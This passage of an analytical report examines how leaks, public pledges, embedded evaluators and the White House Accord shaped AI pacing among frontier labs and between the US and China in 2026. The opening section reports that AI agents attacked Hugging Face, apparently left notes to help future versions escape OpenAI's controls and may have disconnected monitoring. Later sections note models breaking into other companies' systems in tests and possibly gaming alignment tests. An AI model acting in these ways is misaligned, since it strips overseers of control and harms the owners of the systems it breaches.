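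Staff leaked more than OpenAI had disclosed. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes a Reuters report in which three people described notes that an agent had apparently left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's controls. One of the three said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether this had anything to do with Hugging Face. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff showed examples of messages that agents had left for each other in the months before the attack. This made the leak about the notes much easier to believe but did not confirm the claim about monitoring.

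### How rivals and governments responded

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). OpenAI's admission may have prompted them to check their records, or made it less embarrassing to report what they found. Executives at other AI companies called on OpenAI to release more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

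OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned run on hold. Its two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the incident, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without the attack.

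Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it had temporarily paused some training too (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). There is no public evidence that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic's, although it looks like one lab matching another's restraint. Fortune (2026) attributes both pauses partly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic also had its own incidents to investigate.

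The US government did less in public. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an "AI kill switch" bill within days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Rozen and Alper of Reuters reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed his ties to the technology industry for a limited response.

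On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for reviewing new models but did not let them photograph or scan it. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because the companies saw the framework together, each knew that the others had seen it. But they must rely on memory, so two companies that remember a rule differently cannot look it up. Smaller labs that were not present know even less about what the government expects of their larger competitors.

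### Anonymous warnings

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates.

Neither company's published reply confirmed or denied that staff held these views. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. A rival could take this either as a tacit admission or as a routine statement about safety.

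The leaders of each company could ask their own staff whether the report was right, but they couldn't check the half about their rival in the same way. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the thousands of employees at the two companies, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A leader at OpenAI could therefore believe the report was accurate about OpenAI and still doubt that Anthropic's staff were equally worried.

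Signed statements remove some of this doubt. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. After this, OpenAI's leaders could be sure that at least one senior safety researcher at Anthropic was afraid, and that Anthropic knew they knew this.

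Leaks can also reveal that a rival is willing to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a Bloomberg report from 11 September that Altman had told an all-staff meeting he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Rivals might trust remarks to employees more than a public speech, since a leader has less reason to put on a show for his own staff. But a chief executive who addresses a whole company can expect someone to tell a reporter, so Altman may have been speaking to his rivals as well.

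By 5 December, no lab or government had publicly changed its plans because of Mills's report. Ten days after the report, Kaplan published figures confirming that Anthropic had a stronger model than any it had released, but they did not show how many of his colleagues thought the model was unsafe.

### Do leaks speed up races?

The best evidence that they do is Altman's promise after R1 to bring releases forward. Three days later, OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini. WIRED reported that OpenAI had moved the date because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule (*Reasoning in High Gear*).

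The launch of o3-mini does not show that DeepSeek's R1 changed OpenAI's plans much. On 17 January, three days before R1 was released, Altman said that o3-mini would be out in "a couple of weeks", according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). It came out exactly two weeks later. OpenAI might still have moved the launch by a few days or hurried a different product.

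There is no such earlier date to use as a test after the Mythos leak. According to SmarterX, OpenAI already had another model, known as Spud, awaiting release, so its launch would not have been evidence of a reaction. Releases are also so frequent that some will follow a leak by chance. If three rivals each release a major model every three months on average, at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so in the month after any given leak. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by June both companies had filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. That gave them another reason to release impressive models quickly.

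After the Hugging Face incident, most documented changes were towards caution, though some were brief. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, then released it on 3 September (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). A delayed release does not show that a lab has slowed its research, because the lab can keep using and improving the model internally. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint, but Fortune reported that both companies were working on more powerful models at the time.

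The evidence from spending is no clearer. OpenAI announced its $500 billion Stargate project that January, before the market fell over R1, so the project was probably not a response to that fall. Until then, the announcement had seemed likely to extend OpenAI's lead, according to Fortune (2025). The immediate reaction to R1 was to question whether labs needed to spend so much, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman vows ‘better models’* (2025). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitored. Every lab that took the same precaution would have a little less computing power left for the race.

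Governments responded to these events mainly with restrictions. After R1, members of Congress proposed banning federal agencies from using Chinese AI models, and a German regulator asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their app stores, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Neither measure would make American labs develop AI faster. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. Coleman (2026) describes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* how such informal requests gave way to the framework the White House presented in August. The requests came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started that process, though it may have added urgency.

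What people learned may matter more than whether they learned it from a leak. R1 showed American labs that a rival was close behind, and Altman promised to hurry. After the Hugging Face incident showed them that their own models could be dangerous, two labs paused some training. The race models roughly predict this, since rivals have more reason to cut corners when they are close and more reason to hold back when the danger is greater. But the two events were 18 months apart, and by the second, AI models were far more capable and the labs' own employees were petitioning for ways to slow down. OpenAI might have reacted differently to R1 if DeepSeek had released it in August 2026.

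## Public commitments to slow down

When DeepSeek's R1 showed that a rival was close behind, OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly promised to bring releases forward. During 2026, he and the heads of some other labs began to say they would accept slower progress. Rivals learn little about a lab's models from such a statement, and they have to judge without any benchmark whether the lab would really hold back.

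### From Davos to the first essay

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

Both men spoke in public, so it became common knowledge that each claimed to be in a stag hunt, where a lab holds back if the others do. Neither made a promise he was likely to have to keep soon. Each would slow down only if every competitor did, including the Chinese ones, so both labs could race indefinitely without either man breaking his word.

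In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace this research through international coordination. Nobody has surveyed lab staff about what they think staff at rival labs want. The statement is a partial substitute, because signatories at different labs could see that they shared the same worry.

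The signatories were self-selected, so the statement doesn't show what their colleagues think. Most researchers also don't decide how fast their company moves. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which someone can want without thinking it is time to slow down.

Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that he feared a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He saw little value in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour, but he argued that researchers could use an extra year or two productively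 with current models.

His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

After this, rivals could be fairly sure that Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. They could not tell whether Anthropic would slow down alone, because the only step it took alone was to let others watch it. Its leaked share prospectus added to the uncertainty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

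Altman responded quickly. On 12 September, a day after Bloomberg reported that he was open to a joint pause, he pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The two close rivals had now publicly accepted the same kind of inspection, but neither had agreed to limit how fast it developed AI.

### The White House Accord

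On 29 September six executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

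1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signing was well suited to creating common knowledge. The executives signed one document, and several of them then stood behind Trump on the White House driveway while he took questions for about half an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Each company knows that the other five accepted outside audits, and knows that those five know it did too.

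However, none of the four layers they accepted limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. At the same event he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

The signatories and the White House also drew different conclusions from the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. One company could have signed because it expected binding rules to follow, and another because it hoped to avoid them.

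The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could matter more than the text of the agreement, because each company can find out what its rivals think "independent" means and correct any misunderstanding of its own position.

### The second essay

In November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next. It was then common knowledge among rivals that he wanted legal limits on speed that would also bind his own company.

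He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In January he had said he would prefer a pause if everyone paused. These views are consistent if he thinks some country would never join, but a rival can't be certain that he would still accept a universal pause. It is also unclear how far Anthropic already binds itself. Amodei described its voluntary measures as first steps towards following the framework, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

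### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it uses no resources and commits the speaker to nothing. A costly signal is an act that uses up something valuable. The difference matters when a listener can't tell a sincere speaker from an insincere one.

Suppose lab A says it will hold back, and lab B will hold back too if it believes A. A may be sincere and have the stag hunt payoffs from the beginning of the report, or it may be determined to race and have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

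| | If A is sincere | If A is bent on racing |
|---|---|---|
| B doesn't believe A, so both race | 2 | 1 |
| B believes A | 4, because both hold back | 4, because A races alone |
| A's gain from being believed | 2 | 3 |

Whether or not lab A is willing to hold back, it gains if B believes that it is, so it will claim to be willing. The claim alone should therefore not change B's mind about A's sincerity. It can still be useful if B already thinks A is probably sincere, because it shows B which of the two equilibria A expects. Similarly, in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, talk can prevent a race if hostile countries are rare enough.

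A signal of good faith has to cost an insincere lab more than a sincere one. If A could prove its good faith only by burning money, a sincere lab would burn up to 2 units, but a lab bent on racing would burn up to 3, so it could match any amount the sincere lab was willing to burn.

Evaluators can do this if they report quickly. Suppose that letting them in lowers any lab's payoff by 1, because it takes staff time and puts secrets at risk, and that they would expose a lab that raced soon enough for B to race as well. A sincere lab that lets them in gets 4 − 1 = 3, which is better than the 2 it would get without them. A lab that wants to race gets 1 − 1 = 0 if it lets them in and races anyway. If it lets them in and holds back, it gets 3 − 1 = 2, which is better than the 1 it would get without them. B can therefore rely on A without knowing which kind of lab A is. But if the evaluators report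 too late for B to respond, a lab that wants to race gets 4 − 1 = 3 by cheating, so letting evaluators in no longer shows that A will hold back.

The table sorts the acts of 2026 roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Act | Cost | Why a lab bent on racing might do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring a pause if everyone pauses | None | It might never have to pause |
| Signing the accord | Small, since each company chooses its auditor | The accord doesn't limit speed |
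| Proposing legal speed limits | None unless they become law | It might expect the proposal to fail |
| Embedding evaluators | Money, staff time, secrets at risk, possible bad publicity | The evaluators might not measure speed |
| Slowing or delaying training | Time lost to rivals | A short delay might be worth the good publicity |

The July statement doesn't fit in the table because it required no sacrifice from the labs. Any risk fell on the employees who signed it, because some may have annoyed their managers by signing.

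Slowing training is the best signal of the five, because a lab intent on racing values speed most. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Until someone else can check these reports, they are a weak signal, because a company could say the same without having slowed down.

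Restraint can also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a good way to spread safety measures. But a lab has reason to adopt a measure that attracts staff and customers whether or not it would ever slow down, so its rivals should treat the measure as weaker evidence that it would.

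### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to make a lab's restraint visible to others. Amodei promised them ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the evaluators can observe models as they are developed, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff.

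METR had already carried out a similar exercise once, though embedded evaluators are supposed to stay. For a month from mid-February 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according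 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of assessments by four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to the access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord it had signed and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent outside evaluator, so it is easier to fulfil than the pledge.

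Rivals see much less than the evaluators do. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can make METR remove some of the evidence. When Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

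At METR, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This protects against a lab's secrets reaching a competitor through a shared evaluator. It also means that METR can work with both Anthropic and OpenAI without any one person there being able to say which is ahead.

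An evaluator can publicly disagree with the company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A rival that had planned its own speed around that threshold would have learned from METR that Anthropic's judgment about whether its models had reached the threshold could be disputed.

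*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can also dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

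The criticism is fair if embedded evaluators are supposed to replace regulators, but weaker if their job is to inform rivals. Anthropic could end METR's access, but other labs would probably find out and grow suspicious. OpenAI has also worked with METR and can judge how thorough it is. A Chinese lab has no such experience and has more reason to suspect that an American evaluator would cover for an American company.

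It is also unclear what evaluators would verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks talk of verifying is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and a model may do well on a test of alignment only because it learned in training to game the test.

Speed is hard to measure as well. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was so uncertain that if the company promised to slow down by a fifth, METR might not be able to tell whether it had done so. It would be much easier to check a promise not to start a particular training run, or not to use a certain model before a certain date.

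### Ninety days in public

The legislation Amodei suggested in his second essay included a rule that would be easier to check. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supported this rule but wanted to add the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026).

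If each model helps to build the next, a lab could then complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its models worked. Under Patel's version, everyone, including rivals, would also see the launch and could count the days, whereas under Amodei's only the lab and its evaluators would know when the waiting period began. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that long detection lags make pacing harder to sustain, and Patel's rule would stop a lab from using a hidden model to pull further ahead.

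Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. As progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a larger difference in ability between the two. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't help a lab's own research, such as building safeguards for the public and dealing with lawyers and cloud companies. The leading lab may decide it would earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling access to its current best model.

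One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab that can't control a model well enough to sell it certainly shouldn't let it build a stronger one. He compares using such a model only inside the lab to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park.

This argument is convincing if the danger is that the model has aims of its own, but less so if the danger comes from users. A model that follows instructions faithfully may be fairly safe when a lab's researchers use it and dangerous when a terrorist does. If its safeguards fail once in a million attempts, ten million attempts by the public would produce about ten failures. A few thousand employees, whose identities the company knows, would probably produce none.

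The rule would let a lab hold a model back, but the lab would lose research time every week it did so, which would put pressure on it to release too early. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for research during that time unless a counterpart had already been public for 90 days. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography raise the same problem, because operators need time to replace the weak algorithms before more people can look for the flaws.

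Rivals could also learn from a released model by training their own models on its answers. Patel would allow public models to refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to catch up during the 90 days. That would reduce the risk of helping competitors but also hide the ability that rivals most need to know about. Rivals could measure how well the model writes software or proves theorems, but would have to guess how much it speeds up its owner's research.

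As a compromise, outside evaluators could use the model for 90 days in place of the public. Rivals would know less than under Patel's rule and would have to trust the evaluators, but nobody could use the model to build a weapon or train a copy. Patel's rule would require someone inside the lab anyway, to check that the lab wasn't secretly using an unreleased model for research.

### The case against pacing

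Pacing could protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in second place might reasonably read this as a proposal to keep it in second place. Safety rules can also be expensive. Anthropic's billion dollars for evaluation comes to $200 million a year, which a company seeking a valuation in the trillions can afford but most start-ups cannot.

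Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. But a leader that was sincerely afraid would propose much the same thing, so the motive can't be inferred from the fact of the proposal, though it might be inferred from the terms. An offer to slow down until rivals caught up would be far stronger evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down equally, because the leader would be giving up its advantage.

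Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers, with good reason, since such agreements usually harm customers. A pact to delay better products could look like one of these agreements. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

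The law therefore makes common knowledge harder to create. Two labs could learn each other's intentions most directly by meeting to compare training schedules, but their lawyers would probably forbid it. Essays and interviews are legally safer but vaguer. A law that set the same limit for every lab would remove the problem, though the labs would then need to trust the enforcement more than each other. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

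An American law would not bind China, and many critics doubt that China would slow down in return. Advocates of pacing have given it reasons not to. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. In a paper about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic warned that Chinese firms could overtake America if the American government failed to close loopholes that give them access to computing power, and urged America not to squander its advantage. Chinese officials can read this, and Americans know they can, so it is close to common knowledge that the best-known American supporter of pacing wants the United States to stay ahead.

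The Chinese government could see a slowdown on these terms as a request to stop catching up, and the critics may be right that it would refuse. But if it feared losing control of AI, it would have its own reasons to accept a slowdown on more equal terms. A large American lead would also let American labs slow down somewhat without China's cooperation.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Within weeks, though, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump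 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), so Chinese officials had to decide which American position to believe.

An incident channel could make a particular accident common knowledge between the two governments, if one reports it and the other acknowledges the report. But each government can choose whether to use the channel. If China reported nothing for a year, American officials could not tell whether there had been no accidents or China had kept them quiet. Accident reports also wouldn't show how fast either country was developing frontier AI.

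The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

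The words Trump and Xi said to each other in the same room may be common knowledge between them, but they may have understood those words differently. "Guardrail" could mean a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a limit on training or a promise to report accidents. If Trump had one of these in mind and Xi another, each could believe they had agreed and be wrong about what the other would do.

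The generals, officials and companies who would have to carry out an agreement can rely only on the published accounts. An American commander who hears of Bessent's remark can't tell whether his Chinese counterpart has orders to keep humans involved, or whether the counterpart thinks the Americans have such orders. A Chinese commander who handed a decision to a machine would break no promise in the written statements from the talks.

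The reported points also do not address the speed of development. A country can keep humans in charge of its weapons while racing to build better AI for them. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, they signed the same text and each could quote the other's promise back to it, which the United States and China cannot do with "joint guardrails".
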